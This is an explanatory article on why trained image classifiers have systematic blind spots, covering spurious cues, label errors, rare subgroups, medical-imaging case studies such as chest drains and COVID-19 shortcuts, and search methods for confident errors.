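# Blind Spots in Trained Image Classifiers: Why Systematic Errors Are Hard to Find and Explain

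## What a blind spot is and why average accuracy hides it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog" or "malignant" and "benign". Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on one particular kind of picture, which researchers call a blind spot. Better networks have not removed the problem. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) write in *CB-SLICE* that deep learning models with strong average performance often make systematic errors on specific groups.

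Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give a hypothetical but realistic example in which all the dogs in the training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the animals perfectly in these pictures, so a classifier might learn to ignore other useful features, such as whiskers and nose shape. It would then consistently label white dogs as cats, with high confidence. If the developers set aside some of the same pictures for testing, the test set would contain no white dogs either, and the classifier could label every picture correctly.

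### Training, testing, confidence and embeddings

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with very many adjustable values called weights. The network takes a picture as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour and computes one score for each possible label. To train it, developers collect correctly labelled images. A training program repeatedly runs these images through the network, measures the gap between the scores and the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the gap. Any regularity in the images that predicts the label helps reduce the gap, and nothing in the procedure specifies which features of a dog, for example, should count.

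A network can do well on the images it was trained on without doing well on new ones, so developers keep some labelled images out of training. The skin-lesion classifier in *MelanomaNet* (2025) is a typical case. Of 25,331 labelled images, 17,731 were used for training, 3,800 for validation (which developers generally use to compare versions of a model), and 3,800 for testing. The classifier labelled 85.6% of the test set correctly.

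Many classifiers also return a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each label. A score of 0.98 can be read as a 98% chance of being right only if someone has checked that images with that score get the right label 98% of the time. Even then, the match can hold on average but fail for some group of images. The score comes from the same weights as the label, so a network that relies on colour will produce high scores whenever the colour is clear.

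The embedding is less visible to users but matters more for what follows. Shortly before producing the final scores, the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding of the picture. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that produce lists of between 384 and 1,024 numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space, where images that the network processes in similar ways lie close together. The network's standards of similarity need not match a person's. For example, a network that had learned only colour would presumably place a white dog among the white cats.

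### A definition, and what it leaves to judgement

Let S be the set of all test images that share some property a person can name, let C be a set of comparable images, and let m be a margin chosen in advance. S is a blind spot of the classifier if

accuracy on C − accuracy on S > m.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) similarly defines a blind spot as a coherent set of images, meaning images united by a human-understandable concept, on which the classifier performs significantly worse by some chosen metric. Both definitions leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

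The margin has to exceed what chance produces. If the true accuracy on some kind of image is 60%, the accuracy measured on 300 such images will typically be within about 3 points of that figure, but with only 30 images it will typically be off by up to 9. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the best and worst of several groups will differ even when the classifier handles all of them equally well, because each group contains a finite number of patients. Beyond chance, the size of the margin depends on how serious a mistake is, and no formula determines it. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) made a related choice about how much overall performance a fairness correction may sacrifice. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5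 is guessing, 1 is perfect). They allowed a loss of 0.02, which is of the same order as the variation between their training runs, and they describe this limit as a convention with no clinical validation.

Whether an audit finds a gap between groups can depend on which patients it compares and which metric it uses. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models for differences between race groups. When all patients were pooled, 40 models had a statistically significant difference in AUROC, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The hospitals contributed the race groups in different proportions, so part of the pooled gap could have been a gap between hospitals. In one of these hospitals, 107 of the models differed significantly in their rate of false alarms, even though none differed significantly in AUROC. For every 100 X-rays without the finding in question,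 the worst-off group had a median of 12 more false alarms than the best-off group.

The definition requires S to be nameable because otherwise anyone could collect a classifier's mistakes into a set, on which accuracy is zero, and call it a blind spot. S must also contain all the test images that fit the name, including those the classifier gets right. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery* gives the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on zebras with people, and a search method that returns only the 10% it gets wrong. Every image in that set shows a zebra with a person, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier always fails on such images.

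The measured accuracy gap also depends on how finely the images are grouped. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) divided the same test images first into three skin-tone groups and then into six. The accuracy gap between groups grew for all three networks, in one case from 5.1 to 11.5 percentage points. Some of that growth is probably due to chance, because using more and smaller groups produces more extreme values. But coarse groups can also hide real differences. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that classifiers risked being less accurate for people with unusual skin tones, even within the majority group.

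An error is systematic if it recurs across images that share a property. Any imperfect classifier will make some scattered errors, which have nothing in common, such as misclassifying a blurred cat in one image and a half-hidden dog in another. The distinction matters because a developer who learns that a classifier fails on white dogs can, for instance, collect pictures of white dogs, whereas unrelated mistakes suggest no particular remedy.

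A blind spot is a set of images, so it also differs from an unknown unknown, the term that Lakkaraju and colleagues use for a single image that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. (An error with low confidence is a "known unknown", since the score indicates doubt.) The white dogs are a blind spot made up of unknown unknowns, but a confident error on one unusual photograph may not be part of any wider pattern. A blind spot may also consist mostly of low-confidence errors, which a search for confident ones would miss.

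### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 300 of them show white dogs. A classifier labels 60% of the white dogs correctly and 97% of everything else. It makes 120 errors on the white dogs and 291 on the other 9,700 images. With 411 errors in total, its overall accuracy is 95.9%.

Accuracy on white dogs is 37 points lower than on the other images, but this lowers the average by only about one point. In general, a group lowers the average by its accuracy gap multiplied by its share of the test set, here 37 × 0.03 = 1.1 points. Even if the classifier got every white dog wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 94.1%.

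The developer cannot compare 95.9% with 97%, because the 97% is accuracy on everything except white dogs, and nobody can calculate that without knowing which images show white dogs. A second classifier that made 411 scattered errors would have the same average. A larger test set would not help, because ten times as many images in the same proportions would give 95.9% again, with a smaller margin of error.

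Labels for the 300 would settle the matter. The developer would count 180 correct answers, far too few for chance to explain. But test sets seldom come with such labels. They do record the class of each image, which is needed to compute accuracy, so failures on a whole class are easy to find. The classifier in *MelanomaNet* had an overall accuracy of 85.6% but detected only 74.5% of the melanomas, and its developers could report this without any extra labelling. A class label does not record the colour of a dog or the skin around a lesion, however, so someone has to add that information. Doing so efficiently means anticipating every relevant kind of failure, as *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery* notes, and a developer who could do that would have much less need to search for blind spots.

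### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) added the missing labels in a test of three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a photographed face as male or female. Existing collections of test faces were poorly suited to this. In IJB-A, a United States government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a medical scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

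| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 65.3% | 99.7% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the predefined group it handles worst. IBM's was 65.3%, on a task where guessing is right about half the time.

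The averages in the table are lower than they would have been on an older benchmark, because this one contains more of the kinds of faces the services often misclassified. The same IBM classifier, with the same accuracy on each of the four combinations of sex and skin shade, would have had an overall accuracy of about 95% instead of 87.9% if the mix of people had matched that of IJB-A.

IBM's service was the only one of the three to return confidence scores. They were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. The lower scores were only a partial warning, because a user without skin-type labels could not have connected them with a group.

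The labels showed where the classifiers failed but not why. One possible cause was image quality, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore checked the South African portraits separately, where resolution and pose were consistent, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They still cautioned that the cause might be something correlated with skin type, such as facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. A later analysis by Muthukumar, cited in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect on these classifiers' decisions.

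After the study exposed disparities in their systems, the companies it named updated those systems and substantially narrowed the gaps, according to a 2019 follow-up audit described in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* recounts that the same line of research found similar disparities at Amazon, which the first audit had not covered.

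### Skin-lesion classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Buolamwini and Gebru had pointed out that measuring how well skin-cancer classifiers worked on different skin types required data that recorded skin characteristics. Some such data now exist, and on balance they suggest that classifiers still perform worse on darker skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2020 and pooled the results of those that gave enough statistical detail. The pooled AUROC was 0.88 overall, but 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Only six of the 18 studies had broken their results down by skin tone, and the comparison was exploratory, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

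Lotfinia and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference by skin type in any of the eight dermatology models in their main comparison. But their test could have missed a gap of the size that Tjiu and Lu report. It included 2,394 images of skin types I and II and only 689 of types V and VI, and in the typical model a difference in AUROC had to exceed about 0.074 to be detected. Dark skin is scarce in the field's image collections generally. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) reports that types V and VI make up 5.8% of the archive it examined.

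For some well-known classifiers, we can't yet tell whether a high average score hides a blind spot. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, audited the winner of a 2020 melanoma-detection contest that drew more than 3,300 teams. The winning classifier's AUROC was 0.949 on the contest's 10,982 test images, but those images have no skin-type labels. The auditors therefore used a second collection of 603 lesions with skin-type labels. It contains 22 lesions on type IV skin, three of them melanomas, and none on types V and VI.

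## How training data create blind spots

A network's loss on an image measures the gap between its scores and the right answer, and training lowers the average loss over all the training images. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the labelled class, so a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 and a score of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) writes this average as a sum in which each group of images contributes its average loss times its share of the images. The network can therefore do very badly on a small group while barely affecting the overall average, just as with average accuracy in testing.

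Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (*Domino*, 2022) surveyed published failures and found three common causes in the data. A kind of image may be rare, its labels may be wrong unusually often, or a spurious cue may point to the wrong label for it. A spurious cue is a visual feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. They also built datasets with these flaws on purpose. Because a flaw in the data does not always produce a blind spot, they kept only the datasets on which a trained classifier did at least 10 percentage points worse on the affected images.

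### Rare kinds of image

Suppose 1% of the training images show an unusual kind of fracture, and the network's average loss on them is 2.0. These images contribute 0.02 to the overall average loss. A change in the weights that halved their loss would reduce that contribution by 0.01. If the same change raised the average loss on the other 99% by slightly more than 0.01, the overall average would go up, so training would push the weights the other way.

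Large networks can often fit every training image, which removes this trade-off, but rare cases still cause problems. A network can fit ten X-rays of an unusual fracture by responding to incidental details in those images. Fitting a thousand that way is much harder, because the details vary across images that share the same fracture.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for this effect in a classifier that detects hip fractures. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The classifier detected 98.1% of all the fractures but only 91.1% of the cervical ones (fractures through the neck of the thigh bone), which made up 13% of the fractures. By these figures, about 7 of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical. It detected 90.0% of the 38 fractures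 the radiologist described as subtle. Some cervical fractures may also have been subtle, so their rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Rarity alone does not make a classifier fail. In a second collection of bone and joint X-rays, called MURA, implanted metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, yet a classifier classified these more accurately than the other abnormal images. Metal is bright and has sharp edges, so a network can probably learn to recognize it from few examples.

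In the extreme case, the training set contains no images of a certain kind, so that kind has no effect on the loss. This can happen when a new kind of image appears after training has finished. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that the clinically important groups of COVID-19 patients kept changing with new variants, vaccination and treatments.

### Labels that are wrong more often for one kind of image

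The training program treats every recorded label as correct. Suppose 100 X-rays show mild joint degeneration, and the people who labelled them marked 60 as abnormal and 40, by mistake, as normal. If the network cannot tell the 60 from the 40, its average loss is lowest when it gives all 100 a score of 0.6, the fraction labelled abnormal. The classifier would still label all 100 correctly, though without much confidence.

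If 40 of 100 degenerated joints are mislabeled "normal", the best score for "abnormal" that the network can learn for these images is 0.6. Adding 50 healthy joints that look much the same to the network lowers that score to 0.4, because only 60 of the 150 similar images are labeled "abnormal". The classifier then labels every degenerated joint as normal. The same 40 mistakes would barely change any score if they were scattered over a large dataset.

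The MURA X-ray dataset seems to contain an example. Its labels record only whether an X-ray is normal or abnormal. A radiologist who reviewed them found that 92% of the images with fractures were labeled abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 MURA cases. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The gap could come from the bad labels or from the disease's faint visual signs, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Rarity cannot explain it, because degenerative disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that labels drawn from clinical practice are often less accurate for minor findings, because radiologists tend to leave them out.

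### Spurious cues

If the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 training images of waterbirds and landbirds, a rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the images correctly. It misclassifies all 50 images in which the background and bird do not match.

The rule also does well on the training loss. A network that always gave both classes a score of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69. One that gives 0.95 to whichever class usually appears against the background has an average loss of 0.20. The network can therefore remove about 71% of the loss without using any feature of the birds.

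Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this situation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background.

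Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on Waterbirds until it labelled every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the four groups weighted by their shares of the training set, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst was 60.0%.

### Why networks tend to learn the simpler cue first

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each batch of images. A lake fills much of the picture and looks similar in hundreds of images, so those images all shift the weights in roughly the same direction. Waterbirds vary more, since a pelican hardly resembles a puffin and either may be large or small in the frame and face any direction. Their effects on the weights therefore partly cancel.

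When several features predict the label, networks tend to rely on those that are easy to fit, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe this tendency, which researchers call simplicity bias, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Researchers have observed it in many networks, but it may not hold for every network and dataset. Which features are easy to fit also depends on the network, including what it learned from any earlier training on other images.

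The Waterbirds experiments show the order of learning. After a single pass through the training images, the network of Sagawa and colleagues had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would have scored 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. The network needed many more passes, up to 300, to reach 60.0% on the worst group.

If a network learns the background first, most of its early errors should be on mismatched images. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share for a network whose label agrees with the background 98% of the time, when 5% of images are mismatched. The network gets 98% of the mismatched images wrong, which is 4.9% of all images, and 2% of the matched images wrong, which is 1.9%. Mismatched images therefore account for 4.9 / (4.9 + 1.9),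 or about 72%, of the errors.

Garg and colleagues also built a classifier that repeatedly sorts images into easy and hard branches according to whether it labelled them correctly. It sent 82% of the landbirds on water to the hard branches. In a collection of skin lesion photographs where the spurious cue was a patch in the image, it sent only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch to the hard branches. Early errors evidently follow a spurious cue more closely in some datasets than in others.

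### Memorised exceptions

Once a network has learned the background rule, the 50 mismatched images account for about three quarters of the remaining loss, so training keeps adjusting the network to fit them. It can do this by making the network respond to features of the birds, which would also help on new images, or to incidental details of those 50 photographs, such as the angle of one gull's wing. Using the incidental details lowers the training loss just as well, but a new gull in a forest will not have them, and the network will again label it by the background.

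In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of why large networks so often memorise. A large network can fit every training image in many different ways, and training seems to favour those that require less memorising. Suppose the bird features that the network can detect give the wrong answer for 100 of the 1,000 images, and the background gives the wrong answer for 50. The network would have to memorise the exceptions in either case, so it would have 50 fewer images to memorise if it relied on the background.

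They tested the idea on simulated data, where they could set the strength of the cue. With 3,000 training examples, 90% of which agreed with the cue, large models had an error rate of about 55% on the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When they made the exceptions as common as the other examples, or replaced the cue with noise, large models did better than small ones.

The same happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. Among networks trained to classify hair colour, the smallest had a worst-group error rate of 25.6%, while those large enough to fit all the training images had rates above 60%. In these experiments, however, the training procedure gave extra weight to the rare groups. With ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on those groups, so using a smaller network does not solve the problem by itself.

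*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues that memorising the exceptions brings the training loss to zero too early, so training stops before the network has learned more useful features. It also notes that memorisation is sometimes harmless or even necessary.

Researchers also have some evidence about where in a network memorising happens. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds and then switched off up to three of its channels, units that each respond to one pattern across the image. They chose the channels with the largest weights or those to which the loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy shifted by up to 12.0 percentage points on the mismatched groups and by at most 2.2 points on the matched ones.

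Accuracy on mismatched test images stayed relatively stable, as expected if the channels had stored details of particular training images. Without this result, the earlier finding could mean only that the mismatched images were borderline cases, which any damage to the network would cause it to misclassify. The network had not memorised all the exceptions, since its training accuracy on images of landbirds on water was only 47.8%. But its accuracy on each mismatched group was about 12 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with less than 1.5 points lower on the matched groups.

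### Chest drains, hospitals and COVID-19

Spurious cues also occur in real medical images. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was present for every pneumothorax in the test set.

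Drains appeared in 80% of these cases. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for cases without one. Most patients without a drain have not been treated yet, so the classifier was worst on the people who most needed a diagnosis. The comparison does not prove that the classifier responded to the drain itself, since treated and untreated lungs may differ in other ways.

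A cue can also be much less visible than a tube. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an Indiana hospital network. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The difference came partly from the patients and partly from the labelling, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted cases where a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

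A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Recognising the hospital helps to rank a mixed set of patients but does not help to rank patients within one hospital. Ranking the mixed set by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network's AUROC was 0.815 on the Indiana images, which were not used in training.

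A second network, trained to recognise which hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in those rates. Every set had 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

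| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is stronger evidence than the chest-drain comparison because the researchers changed the suspected cause and held the rest fixed. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

In the training data for the early COVID-19 classifiers, source and label were perfectly correlated. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated how several research groups had assembled their data. Every image with COVID-19 came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many copied from scientific publications, and every image without it came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections would therefore separate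 the classes without exception.

The resulting networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared in a test that counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely that the networks did worse just because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

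DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the small left/right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. This lowered the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the first image by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the second by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

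Careful collection seems to remove some cues. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative cases in four COVID-19 datasets. They could in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other cues, because sharpness and contrast are only two of many possibilities. DeGrave and colleagues had also trained networks on the Spanish images, which came from one region and one research team, and those networks did badly on the images from the NIH and the online collection.

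According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures in medical imaging tend to concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups that the available records do not always identify. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about properties of the image signal that clinical logs leave out. Zech and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They discovered only by looking through the images that the emergency department's scanner stored them with black and white reversed.

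### Why a test set from the same source hides the problem

The test images are usually a random sample of the collection. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the collection, it will match in about 95% of the test images, so a rule that uses only the background will score about 95% on the test too.

Even a developer who suspected that the classifier relied on the background could learn little from the 10 exceptions. If the true accuracy on such images were 60%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 15 points. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set only because they made the images themselves. Delzer and Bender found that the same shortage affects validation images, which makes choosing between versions of a classifier unreliable.

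Labelling errors carry over in the same way. If many degenerated joints are labelled normal in the test set as well as the training set, a classifier that misses them is scored as correct.

More images from the same source would contain the same correlation. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that extra data does not necessarily prevent networks from learning spurious cues. Images from a new hospital are a better test, but some spurious correlations hold at every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a classifier that detects drains could pass a test at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body in images from hospitals they had not been trained on. A COVID-19 classifier that relied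 on either could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital without detecting the disease.

### Equal accuracy, different cues

A developer who knows that the background matches the bird in 95% of 1,000 images still does not know which rule the network learned. A rule based only on the background gets the 50 mismatched images wrong. A rule based on the bird's shape might also get 50 images wrong, but with the same error rate whether or not the background matches. Both rules are 95% accurate overall, but on mismatched images the background rule is 0% accurate and the shape rule is 95% accurate. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the usual accuracy test leave open which of several quite different rules a network ends up with.

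In their Waterbirds experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same images in two ways. One version minimised the average loss, and the other minimised the loss on whichever of the four groups was doing worst. Both labelled every training image correctly, and their average test accuracies were 97.3% and 97.4%. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for the first version and 76.9% for the second.

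The contrast grew when the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting every training image. The first version then had an average accuracy of 95.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%, while the second had 96.6% and 84.6%. The second version evidently depended much less on the background, although no one would have expected this from the averages.

These two versions had different training objectives, but chance can also make models differ. Networks usually begin with some random weights and see the training images in random order. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team trained and audited hundreds of COVID-19 classifiers because the same instructions can produce "a whole range of models".

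The data may also contain cues that nobody has thought of. Even in Waterbirds, where the researchers chose every background, later work found that the bird's size matters too.

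## Searching for confident mistakes one image at a time

A classifier's mistakes may reveal which cue it relies on, which its average accuracy does not. Finding those mistakes is expensive once the classifier is in use, because new images arrive without correct labels and a person has to label each one. An auditor typically has thousands of these images, the classifier's predicted label and confidence score for each, and enough money to have perhaps 100 of them checked.

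The usual way to spend such a budget comes from active learning, a family of methods for improving a classifier with few new labels. Most of these methods select the images on which the classifier is least confident for labelling. This works for errors near the borderline between two classes, but not for white dogs that a classifier labels as cats with a score of 0.98. If the auditor sorts 5,000 images from least to most confident, these dogs will be near the end, and the money will run out before anyone looks at them. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) report a more extreme case in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, where a classifier trained only on zebras, birds and trains labelled an aeroplane as a bird with a score of 0.999.

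### Paying people to fool the classifier

Random checks can find confident errors, but they are slow when the important errors are rare. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, faced this problem with web pages rather than images. They wanted to test a classifier that keeps advertisements off pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains it. If the classifier were right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless. The reviewer would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

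Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for pages that would fool the classifier. Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong. Other, trusted reviewers decided the correct labels.

The payment rules took several attempts. At first, workers had to wait for the reviewers and could not tell whether they were doing well. Once the system showed the classifier's answer immediately, workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find. The researchers then made a separate task for each type of error and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that only a mistake made with 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents.

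For comparison, reviewers checked pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of these pages for the hate-speech classifier and 16% for a second classifier that detected adult content. Among the pages that workers submitted, the figures were 27% and just over 25%. A quarter of the workers' finds were offensive pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence. None of these percentages estimates the classifiers' overall error rates, since the workers were deliberately searching for errors.

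Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors the workers found were just oddities. They trained a new model on these pages alone, to separate the offensive pages that the original classifier had missed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The model did fairly well on other pages from the workers that had been held out of training, so the errors evidently had something in common. But it did badly on the errors from the evenly spread sample, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of error.

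The approach is harder to apply to pictures. Han and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask people to produce images that a classifier gets wrong, and note that such images are also hard to find on the web. Google's 2021 contest avoided these problems by supplying the pictures. Entrants searched Open Images, a public collection, for confusing examples of 24 labels, according to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021). Vandenhof (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gave workers more help by showing them a simple rule that approximates how the model makes its confident predictions, then asked them to find an example that fits the rule but that the model gets wrong.

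### Dividing the images and betting on the worst group

Lakkaraju and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the errors, so people only had to supply labels. The algorithm doesn't need access to the classifier's weights or training data. It searches only images that the classifier has assigned to one chosen class, such as "cat", with a confidence above 0.65. Each label it requests earns one point if the classifier was wrong and zero if it was right, minus a deduction for the person's time. In the image experiment the deduction was 0.2, so an error earned 0.8 points and a correct prediction lost 0.2. The algorithm tries to earn as many points as possible with a fixed number of requests.

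Searching for confident errors assumes that they are concentrated in certain kinds of image and that the features available to the algorithm distinguish those kinds. If either assumption fails, no search can do better than picking images at random.

The algorithm first divides the images into groups. In the image experiment, each picture's features recorded which of a set of small image patches it contained. A candidate group consists of all the pictures that fit a pattern, such as containing one patch and lacking another. The algorithm adds groups one at a time until the groups include every picture. It favours patterns that are short, fit many of the remaining pictures, and bring together pictures with similar features and confidence scores.

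It then has to decide which group to sample next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm requests one label from each group to begin with. After that, it always samples from the group with the highest value of

average points so far + a bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus is larger for groups that it has sampled less, so it does not abandon a group after one unlucky draw.

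Unlike a slot machine, a group of pictures runs out, and each error found leaves one fewer to find. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to old results. It multiplies each one by the number of pictures left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result was recorded. If 40 pictures remained then and 20 remain now, the old result counts half as much.

To test the method, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and of cats that were not black. They then let the algorithm request labels for 20% of the confident "cat" predictions. The algorithm came closer to the best possible score than random sampling, two methods that look for unusual images, and a search that started with the least confident predictions. Three of its groups corresponded to white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats, and it sampled the two groups of dogs much more often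 than the white cats.

### Rewarding errors that cover more images

This scheme gives as many points for a tenth white chihuahua as for the first brown dog. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the bandit would therefore keep searching among similar images. They ran a similar test in which the training data contained no black cats and the search was for cats labelled as dogs. Most of the first five errors that an ideal bandit strategy found were tabby cats near a cage.

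They proposed to score the whole set of errors by how well it covers the test images:

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, s).

The sum runs over all confident predictions x, and c(x) is the classifier's confidence in x. The maximum is over the errors s found so far, so only the error most similar to x counts. The similarity sim(x, s) is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between the two images and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. The similarity is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones.

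An image with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.45 to the total if its most similar known error has a similarity of 0.5. Finding another error close to the first might raise the similarity to 0.6 and the contribution to 0.54. Finding an error in an unexplored region adds much more, because the images around it contribute almost nothing so far.

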